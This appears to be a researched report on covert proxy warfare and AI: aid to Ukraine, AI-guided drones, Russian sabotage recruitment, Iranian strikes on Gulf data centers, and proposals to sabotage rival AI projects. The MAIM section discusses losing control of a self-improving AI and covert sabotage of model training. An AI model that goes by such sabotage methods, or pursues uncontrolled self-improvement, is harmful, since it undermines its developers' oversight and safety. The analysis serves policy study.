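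American military donations to Ukraine fell by 99 percent in 2025, according to Babel's *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*. Total military aid fell by only 15 percent, from an average of €3.46 billion a month before February 2025 to €2.94 billion a month since then, AFP reported in *Ukraine military aid surged in June despite long-term shortages* (2026). A new EU loan of €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 helped raise the total for June 2026 to €7.2 billion, the most since April 2024.

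Europe now pays for most of the aid to Ukraine but still depends on American factories and stockpiles. In the first half of 2026, US companies supplied about 30 percent of what European donors bought from the arms industry for Ukraine, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026). The Patriot system, which can shoot down ballistic missiles, is especially hard to replace. By January 2026, Ukraine was making more than half of its weapons, so its backers have less control over the war than they once did.

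Governments' own totals can overstate how much aid Ukraine has received. Germany reports €100 billion in aid to Ukraine, but the Kiel Institute counts only €41.7 billion of that as actual bilateral aid. Germany spent another €35.9 billion at home, largely on refugees, and the remaining €22 billion is for future military aid.

### Intelligence as leverage

American satellites and sensors help Ukraine detect ballistic missiles, which arrive within minutes. Ukraine cannot stockpile these warnings, so the United States can pressure it immediately by withholding them. Washington briefly did so in March 2025 during a diplomatic confrontation, according to Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026).

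By August 2026, U.S. intelligence sharing with Ukraine was back at full strength, and Ukraine's long-range strikes were battering Russia's oil industry (Livingstone, *‘Everybody loves a winner’*, 2026). Two months later, those strikes caused a new dispute. The Washington Post reported that the United States had threatened to end all intelligence sharing immediately if Ukraine kept hitting refineries (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*, 2026).

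On the night of October 13 to 14, the United States did not warn Ukraine of the first wave of a Russian attack, though it did warn of the next three, according to Сизов. Ukrainian officials said some American intelligence-sharing appeared to have stopped, and blamed the Pentagon (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). President Trump said the sharing was continuing. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said on October 18 that someone had interrupted it and later "de-blocked" it (Reuters, 2026, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*). In December, two of Trump's envoys told senators that the sharing had never stopped.

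The public evidence does not show who is right, because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing warning was a punishment or a technical failure. Sponsors usually use deniability to hide their support for a proxy, but they can also use it to hide that they have withdrawn support.

### What Russia receives

Russia's backers have been less open than Ukraine's, and the figures come mostly from governments that oppose them.

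| Backer | Support | Estimated size | What the backer admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Soldiers, shells, ballistic missiles | More than 14,000 soldiers by early 2025; up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024 | Denied sending troops until April 2025 |
| Iran | Attack drones, then their design and help with a factory | A contract for 6,000 drones, according to leaked documents | Only a few drones, sent before the invasion |
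| China | Machine tools, electronics, drone parts | About 70 percent of Russia's imported machine tools and 90 percent of its imported microelectronics in 2024 | Civilian trade; denies arming either side |

The North Korean figures come from a sanctions monitoring team that 11 governments, including the United States and South Korea, set up in 2024. South Korea's intelligence service estimated that about 2,000 of the soldiers had died by September 2025. The figures for China are American estimates. Chinese companies also sell parts to Ukraine's drone makers, so both armies depend on the same suppliers.

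Iran gave up much of its leverage over Russia when it handed over the design of its Shahed drone, because a backer can stop supplying shells or missile warnings but cannot take back the knowledge of how to build a weapon. Russia now makes its own version in Tatarstan, a region east of Moscow, and Ukraine estimates the output at thousands a month. By 2025, Ukrainian intelligence believed that about 90 percent of the production took place in Russia.

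### What AI does at the front

Most small attack drones need a human pilot, who watches live video and steers by radio. The connection often fails in the last few hundred meters, because jammers protect the target and the drone drops behind trees or hills. Developers therefore add a small computer that can steer without the radio link. The pilot still chooses the target by marking it on the screen, and the computer then finds the same pattern in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the center. Smoke or a similar-looking vehicle can mislead the computer.

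Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, so the average would fall from between five and ten drones to fewer than two.

That estimate comes from people who build and use the drones, not from a controlled test. Units may save guided drones for the easiest targets or give them to their best pilots. The success rate without guidance is also uncertain. The British analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds found in early 2025 that only 20 to 40 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones reached their targets. Compared with that range, guidance would make drones about two to four times as effective, a large gain but smaller than Bondar's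 figures can imply. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which jammers cannot block.

Ukraine's security service said AI also helped in its attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025. It launched 117 drones from trucks parked near the bases, and software could take over when a drone lost its signal. Ukraine claimed the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed ten of those. These figures don't show how many drones needed the software.

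The other main use of AI is sorting video. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects recordings from more than 15,000 drone crews, held 2 million hours of footage by late 2024. A thousand analysts working full time would need about a year to watch it all. Ukraine's defense ministry said that another program, Avengers, was spotting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The ministry did not give an error rate, and the same tank may appear in many videos, so the figure does not show how accurate the program is.

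Russia uses similar technology. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was Chinese and contained a module from the American company Nvidia. These small modules are much easier to obtain than the data-center chips in the smuggling cases because ordinary robots and cameras also use them.

### Who gets the battlefield data

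A company can train a drone to recognize tanks on a test range, but few of the tanks there will be burned, camouflaged or half-hidden, and the company cannot easily recreate Russian jamming. Ukraine has a huge amount of data from real combat. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defense minister in January 2026, had earlier called this data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with its allies.

Ukraine's backers benefit from the war, partly because their companies can try out products in combat. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign arms companies to send new products for its troops to test in combat and report on. That summer the Pentagon was paying Auterion, an American supplier, about $50 million for 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukrainian drones. The kits helped Ukraine and gave Auterion combat experience. The data company Palantir has supplied Ukraine with targeting software since early in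 the war. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, who had a commercial interest in promoting the software, claimed in 2023 that it was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting.

Ukraine tries to keep control of the recordings. In early 2026 it opened a secure system, built with Palantir, in which approved developers can train models on military data without receiving the underlying databases. This protects the data but does less to protect Ukraine's advantage, because a developer that leaves with a trained model has much of what it came for. Whether the developer may sell that model to other armies depends on contracts that outsiders cannot see. Spies can also steal this knowledge, as the thefts from Ukrainian drone makers showed.

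North Korea has gained in a similar way. The sanctions monitors reported that Russia gave it data on how North Korean ballistic missiles performed, which helped improve their guidance. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in early 2025 that the missiles used to land one to three kilometers from their targets but now landed within 50 to 100 meters. If so, South Korea and Japan face more accurate missiles because of the war in Ukraine.

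### Counting the sabotage

European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers since 2022. Russia has made up for some of the loss by hiring outsiders, as Sahuquillo (2026) described in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*. Moscow denies the accusations.

CSIS's yearly counts show that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The IISS found that they almost quadrupled in 2024 (bne IntelliNews, *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says*, 2026). The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and Globsec published the longest list of cases in *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). The Associated Press reached a similar total, according to Redstall's *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (2025).

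| Who counted | Period | Incidents linked to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2022 | 3 |
| CSIS | 2023 | 12 |
| CSIS | 2024 | 34 |
| Associated Press | February 2022 to December 2025 | 145 |
| ICCT and Globsec | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 |

The totals differ because researchers disagree about which acts to include and how much proof to require. Counts for recent years are also incomplete. In its latest update, ICCT added 20 incidents from 2024 that it had missed, often because investigations had only just finished. A low count for 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that Russia had reduced its sabotage. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts that year, but they rarely identify the culprits.

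Poland had the most incidents on ICCT's list, with 31, followed by France with 20. ICCT concludes that support for Ukraine best explains the choice of targets. About 95 percent of the 172 people it identified had no formal link to Russian intelligence.

### The warehouse fire in London

The best-documented case is an arson attack in Leyton, east London, on March 20, 2024. The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) sets out how it happened:

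1. In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from the Leicester area, joined a chat on the messaging service Telegram for supporters of Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. He was soon in touch with two anonymous profiles, "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike", and agreed to carry out "missions" for money.
2. The first target was a pair of warehouses used by companies that shipped goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. Earl offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves.
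3. Reeves recruited his friend Nii Mensah without knowing what was in the warehouses. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and an acquaintance of Asmena drove them there.
4. Rose poured petrol around the building and lit it while Mensah streamed the scene to Earl. A truck driver tried to put the fire out, and residents of nearby flats had to leave.
5. Earl's contacts complained that the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Privet Bot told him to get approval for the next fire in advance.
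6. Earl and Reeves then planned to kidnap a Russian dissident in London and attack his restaurant and wine shop. Police arrested Earl on April 10, before they could act.

The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the judge found no evidence that he received it. Earl was sentenced to 17 years in prison, and the three arsonists to between eight and ten years. They did not know they were working for Wagner, according to Britain's Crown Prosecution Service.

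The Russian leadership had taken direct control of Wagner after a failed mutiny in 2023, so the link to the state is strong. But at least three people stood between the Russian handlers and the man who lit the fire. ICCT classes Earl's group among the "believers" who support the Kremlin, but the judge found that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his praise for Russia may have been role play.

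### Cheap, deniable and hard to control

ICCT found that recruits who traveled abroad for a job typically received only a few hundred euros. S&P Global's *Russia-Directed Sabotage in Europe* (2025) estimated that suspected Russian attacks caused hundreds of millions of euros in physical damage between 2022 and 2025. Police work, guards and trials add to the victims' costs.

Many recruits are poor or in debt. Of those on ICCT's list, 26 percent had a criminal record and eleven were under 18. Recruiters often start with a small task, such as taking a photograph, and raise the pay and the risk later. Some recruits do several jobs, and about 90 percent work with at least one other person, although writers often call them "disposable" or "single-use" agents. If the police catch them, they can reveal little about their employer, and the handlers usually stay in Russia, out of reach. *Russlands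 hybrider Krieg gegen Europa* (Schurter, 2026) reports that a German court sentenced a young Ukrainian to 15 months in August 2026 for working as a Russian agent.

Handlers in Russia cannot watch their recruits work, so they demand video as proof and withhold money if they are dissatisfied. Withholding money may punish an arsonist who does the job badly, but it cannot prevent a fire from spreading to the flats next door. Even a sponsor that keeps its distance can be blamed for a disaster it did not intend. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at shipping centers in Germany, Poland and Britain. American officials feared that another might bring down a cargo plane, and The New York Times later reported that the White House had sent Moscow a warning.

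Russia's political gain from the sabotage is doubtful. The attacks occupy European security services, but there is no clear sign that they have reduced support for Ukraine. Military aid in the first half of 2026 almost matched the 2025 level, according to the Kiel Institute, but financial and humanitarian aid was well below it. Nobody knows how much governments would have given without the sabotage.

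### Is AI recruiting the saboteurs?

There is no good public evidence that Russia uses AI to recruit or direct these people. The judge in London treated Privet Bot, despite its name, as one of several anonymous recruiters, and it behaved like a person. The Independent reported that it told Earl to use *The Americans*, a television series about Soviet spies, as a manual. ICCT traces other recruits to Telegram, TikTok, friends, former neighbors and prison contacts. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, identifies one recruiter as a Cuban-born dance teacher who hired at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024.

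The rest is conjecture. A model could search chat groups for people in debt, write to thousands of them in their own languages and check the videos they send back. The operator who used Claude to look for informants in Syria automated the first two steps. If Russia did the same, a few handlers could manage many more recruits, and might not need middlemen such as Earl, whose boasting and careless hiring put the operation at risk.

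More messages would not necessarily mean more successful attacks. Russia can already reach large audiences cheaply, and the Telegram channel that advertised Privet Bot had more than 500,000 subscribers. It has more trouble finding people willing to commit a serious crime for a stranger and able to do it well. Automated recruiting would also give police more chances to pose as volunteers, and every conversation would leave a record on a server.

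## Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran used its own forces and claimed the attacks, unlike Russia, which pays strangers to burn warehouses in Europe. Neither host country had openly endorsed the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, but both hosted American troops and data centers. By the autumn, data centers in Russia and Ukraine had also burned.

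### How American computers came to the Gulf

Large AI data centers need a lot of electricity and money, and the Gulf monarchies have both. In May 2025 President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. The developer is G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned with OpenAI and other American companies. Under the agreement, the UAE would also invest in data centers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

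The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for advanced American chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) adds that G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei, and calls the arrangement a "loyalty test". Hosting American computers put valuable American property within easy range of Iranian drones, though it does not make the UAE an American proxy, because hosting them does not require the UAE to fight anyone.

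### The strikes

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| March 1 | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE; within days Amazon also reports damage in Bahrain |
| March | Iran's Revolutionary Guards declare American technology sites in the region legitimate targets |
| April | Iran's armed forces release a video threatening Stargate UAE |
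| June | Qatar and Pakistan broker a deal that collapses within weeks |
| July 21 | Iran strikes Amazon's Bahrain site again |
| September 15 | Amazon says it cannot recover some customers' data |
| November 30 | Iran threatens American data centers across the region |

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military branch that runs most of the country's missile program, said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Their March announcement covered sites linked to 18 American companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Intel (财联社, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*, 2026).

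By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers between them, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). American forces struck one of these, an Iranian data center, in response. CNN dates the first attack on a data center in Bahrain to April 30, but Amazon had reported drone damage there in early March.

### What Amazon's customers lost

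Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should stay online if a fire or flood hits one of them. *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* (Nhamo, 2026) reports that the March attack took two of the UAE region's three zones offline. Banking apps stopped working. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

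On September 15 Amazon told customers that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain had reached several zones and exceeded what the system was built to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. It is not known how much of the lost data had no other copy.

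Availability zones protect well against accidents but poorly against deliberate attacks. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That calculation doesn't hold when an attacker targets all three, because the losses are no longer independent. The remedy is to keep a copy of the data in a distant country, but some governments require banks and public offices to store their data within the country.

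The damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline in mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon said it was replacing the equipment and would report its progress "in the coming months".

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the AI campus soon after the first attacks. The original plan was for a single site of about 10 square miles, but Reuters' sources now expect a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems.

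Nobody has published the cost of these changes, and Reuters could not determine how much they would delay the project. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase will remain near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. Khazna, a G42 company, has finished the first two buildings, which have room for 200 megawatts of computing, and is preparing to bring them into service (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

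Dispersal limits what one attack can destroy. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts evenly among ten sites, losing one would remove a tenth of that capacity. But the UAE would have ten sites to defend, and the companies would find it harder to train a single large model across all of them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Even an underground data center would be partly exposed, because some of its power lines and cooling equipment have to be on the surface.

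OpenAI had planned to take 20 percent of the campus, or 1 gigawatt, as much as the whole first phase. By mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal. Two days later the Russian news agency Prime, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had put its leasing plans on hold (Prime, *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ*, 2026). OpenAI had told Reuters that it was making "good progress".

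OpenAI still does business in the UAE. On November 2 it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Under one of them, OpenAI's models run on chips inside the UAE and check permit applications against government rules. The agreements mainly concern the use of OpenAI's models and commit the company to far less than a lease on a gigawatt of computing power would.

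Other companies may hesitate because of insurance. CNN reported that insurance for data centers was becoming much more expensive and that some insurers would not accept certain risks.

### Why Iran attacked them

Iran officially justifies the attacks on military grounds. After the July attack, it said Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon does share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

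This shows that Amazon works for the US military, but not that the military used Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon runs separate data centers in the United States for classified American work. The Gulf sites might still have handled some military work, and neither Amazon nor the Pentagon has much reason to disclose it.

Iran's threats point more to economic pressure as the motive. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that attacks on data centers could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Rezaei said that every American family's investments would be affected. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, the threat extended to data centers still under construction, which cannot be processing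 military intelligence. Iran has also attacked refineries and tourist sites in neighboring countries, which fits a campaign to make the war expensive for America's partners.

There is less evidence that Iran wanted to slow American AI development. The damaged sites belonged to ordinary cloud regions that Amazon opened in 2019 and 2022, and American companies train their best models mostly in the United States. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The attacks could still slow American AI by scaring investors away from a region with the money and energy to build more data centers.

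Responsible Statecraft blames the attacks on the decisions that put data centers in the Gulf. It argues that the Gulf states sided with Washington, Washington used commercial clouds in its wars, and Iran predictably came to see the data centers as targets. The magazine's publisher, the Quincy Institute, campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy. The argument explains why Iran singled out American technology companies, and why G42 was one of only two non-American firms on an Iranian target list. It does not explain the wider campaign, because Iran would probably have fired on the UAE and Bahrain anyway for hosting American forces.

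Iran earned nothing from Amazon's servers, so it had no financial reason to spare them. In Angola, by contrast, Cuban troops guarded an American company's oil installations because the government they were defending needed the revenue.

### What a drone costs and what it can destroy

Western estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000. The table uses the higher figure.

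| Data center | Cost | Drones for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo, Russia | About $75 million | 1,500 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | $7.6 billion | 152,000 |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 gigawatt | $37.9 billion | 758,000 |

The Stargate figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Reuters gives $30 billion for the full gigawatt.

These ratios exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because one drone doesn't destroy a whole data center and most drones never arrive. A fairer test is whether the average drone destroys more than it costs. If *c* is the price of a drone, *p* the share that get through and *D* the damage each hit does, the attack costs less than the damage when

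*p* × *D* > *c*

If air defenses stop 95 percent of drones that cost $50,000 each, the attacker spends $1 million per hit. A single rack of Nvidia's best chips costs about $3 million, so destroying one rack would do more damage than that. Leaked documents suggest that Russia paid Iran about $193,000 each for its first Shaheds. At that price the attacker would spend almost $4 million per hit, which is still only the cost of one or two racks.

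A Patriot interceptor costs the defender about $4 million, as much as 80 drones. Ukraine now brings down many Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If Gulf states can do the same, hosting data centers will look less risky, though these small interceptors do not work against ballistic missiles.

### Data centers in Russia and Ukraine

At least one physical attack on a data center came before 2026, although CNN described such attacks as unique to that year. Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data center early in the 2022 invasion. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before so that ministries could store data on cloud servers abroad, and the government kept working.

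In late September 2026, Russian strikes damaged at least six commercial data centers in Ukraine, according to Nhamo. Moscow said the centers processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces but offered no evidence. The attacks may have begun earlier, since a Chinese news site published an article on September 12 about why Russia had turned to such targets (China.com, *俄军为何转向打击乌数据中心*, 2026).

On October 8 a drone set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. It belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and the fire disrupted Yandex's cloud services. The servers stood in a converted part of a machine-tool plant, so the plant may have been the intended target. Zelensky said only that Ukraine "always responds in kind". Another drone attack shut down a Yandex data center in the city of Vladimir.

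The strategy scholar Phillips O'Brien sees the attacks on Yandex as a sign of how war is changing. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), he expects both sides in future conflicts, even those short of war, to attack data centers. The attacks on Yandex immediately affected services, but they do not yet show that losing a data center changes what an army can do. Customers can move to other sites, as most of Amazon's did.

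### The law on objects with two uses

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets two tests for a lawful target. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but most lawyers consider both tests binding on all states.

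A data center that meets both tests is a military objective, even if banks and hospitals use it too, because the law has no middle category for "dual-use" objects. The attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths, injuries and damaged buildings count as harm, but lawyers disagree about whether lost data does.

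Under these rules, Iran would have needed good reason to believe that the particular buildings served American forces or soon would. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. The best-known precedent is NATO's bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade in 1999, which killed 16 people. NATO said the building was part of the army's communications network. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the UN war crimes prosecutor accepted this reasoning, but questioned whether stopping propaganda alone would have justified the attack.

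Rezaei's threat to American families' wealth weakens Iran's legal case, because most governments do not accept that damaging an enemy's economy is a military advantage. The United States takes a broader view. Its military's legal manual allows attacks on economic objects that help sustain a war, such as oil exports, and Iran could cite this interpretation in its own defense.

It is hard to prove whether data centers are being used for military work. Andrew Reddie, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN, "They don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" Cloud companies constantly shift work between machines and keep their customers' business private. An attacker can therefore allege military use, and the owner may be unable to disprove it without revealing what its customers do.

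Iran also needed a legal ground for attacking the UAE and Bahrain at all. Belligerents may not attack neutral territory, although a state that lets others launch attacks from its soil may lose that protection. Under a 1907 convention on neutrality, a neutral country need not stop warring states from using its telegraph and telephone cables. Some lawyers apply the same rule to the internet. If the rule covers cloud services, neither country lost its neutrality just by hosting Amazon, though either might have lost it by hosting active military operations.

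### Why Iran might use proxies next time

There is no good public evidence that any of Iran's allied groups has attacked a data center in the Gulf. The most capable are the Houthis, who control northwestern Yemen, and several militias in Iraq. The Houthis have been fighting Saudi Arabia with growing intensity in recent months, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026), so they already have their own reason to hit Saudi targets. They can also reach Abu Dhabi, where they killed three people at a fuel depot in January 2022. Two weeks later, a little-known Iraqi militia said it had launched drones at the UAE.

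An attack in September 2019 shows what Iran could gain from using a proxy. Drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities and briefly cut the country's output by about half. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but UN investigators doubted their claim. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it, but neither country bombed Iran in response.

Iran had little to gain from deniability in March 2026, because American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing it. It would gain much more after a ceasefire, when an open attack could restart the war. If a proxy carried out the attack, the United States might retaliate in Yemen or Iraq instead of Iran, as it did in January and February 2024 after attacks by the Houthis and Iraqi militias. Using a proxy would also let Iran keep denying that it attacks its neighbors. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on December 5 that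 Iran aims only at American bases in the region and that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand". His account is hard to reconcile with the Revolutionary Guards' claim that they attacked Amazon on purpose.

But using proxies would weaken Iran's threats. In October, Iran threatened to strike data centers, AI sites, undersea cables and oil facilities in seven Gulf countries if the United States and Israel resumed their attacks, according to Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026). This threat can deter the United States only if American leaders believe Iran controls whether the strikes happen. If the Houthis hit a data center for their own reasons, Iran could be blamed for breaking its implicit promise not to strike unless those attacks resumed, even if it had tried to keep that promise.

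In early December the two sides were still at war and competing for control of the Strait of Hormuz, though they were exchanging strikes less often. Officials from Qatar and the UAE met US Vice President JD Vance on December 3 to try to revive negotiations. Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues report in *Middle East conflict* that Trump had ruled out any further deal with Iran.

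## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI project

Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf mainly to make a war more expensive for the United States. A year earlier, the American paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had described another reason to attack them, which was to stop a rival from building an AI powerful enough to dominate every other country. The paper predicted that states would threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, and that these threats would deter them all from trying to win outright. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The main weakness of MAIM is that neither side may be able to tell when the other has become dangerous. The closest precedent, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, delayed the program but did not stop it.

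### The case for threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when their paper appeared. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

They expect the most dangerous step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A country that started one might turn a small lead into a huge one within months and then develop weapons to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of what it had built. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so the authors expect them to disrupt the project rather than wait. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they asked American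 readers to imagine Beijing in the lead and close to an AI that could improve itself.

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because a developer who expects sabotage from any source has a reason to hold back.

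Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Its proponents expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises. They recommend that governments discuss the standoff in advance to make it safer, and they deny that they are calling for attacks.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state would start with the mildest, which gives its rival time to back down.

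| Step | Example | What the attacker must know | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Recruiting a researcher | Which companies and sites matter | Get access and stay unnoticed |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with training so that a model turns out worse | How the developer trains and tests its models | Cause damage that looks like an ordinary failure |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data center's cooling or power | Which site is doing the dangerous work | Break into industrial control systems |
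| Physical strike | Hitting a data center with missiles or drones | The same, with near certainty, and who else uses the building | Get past air defenses and withstand retaliation |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | How far the rival will go in response | Fight a larger war, or stop one |

The country under attack must also recognize the early attacks as warnings, know what it would have to stop doing, and be able to show that it has stopped. But covert sabotage works best when it looks like an accident, so an attacker that wants its sabotage to be understood as a warning has to give up some deniability.

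The paper describes physical strikes on data centers as probably unnecessary. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions is longer and more severe. It includes assassinating leading researchers and secretly hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage power lines, much as Russia hires arsonists in Europe. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics over a wide area.

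Other writers propose sabotage to help one side win. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, propose a secure national project tied to intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. They also describe how China might do the same to the United States. Chinese spies would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what they needed, including model weights, and secretly sabotage the company's further work while Chinese companies finished developing the technology.

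### What Stuxnet achieved

The United States and Israel developed the Stuxnet malware to slow Iran's uranium enrichment, though neither has acknowledged it. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, which spun at very high speed and often broke on their own. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version, apparently active by late 2007, that closed valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. This could damage many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious. The malware also took over the monitoring system so that the operators saw nothing wrong. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed.

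The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the program in. A Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, reportedly helped. Even a computer attack may therefore need a person at the site if the target computers are offline.

In November 2009 international inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Iran took about 1,000 of them (11.5 percent) out of service over the next few months. Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that these machines had broken, and thought Stuxnet could explain why so many had failed at once. Iran never published the cause, so the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of the damage.

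The delay is harder to measure. In February 2011 the same researchers called the attack's effect significant and said it had "rattled the Iranians", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). They also concluded that it had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years. The officials may have compared Iran's progress with what it would have achieved without the attack, but they also had a reason to think well of their own operation.

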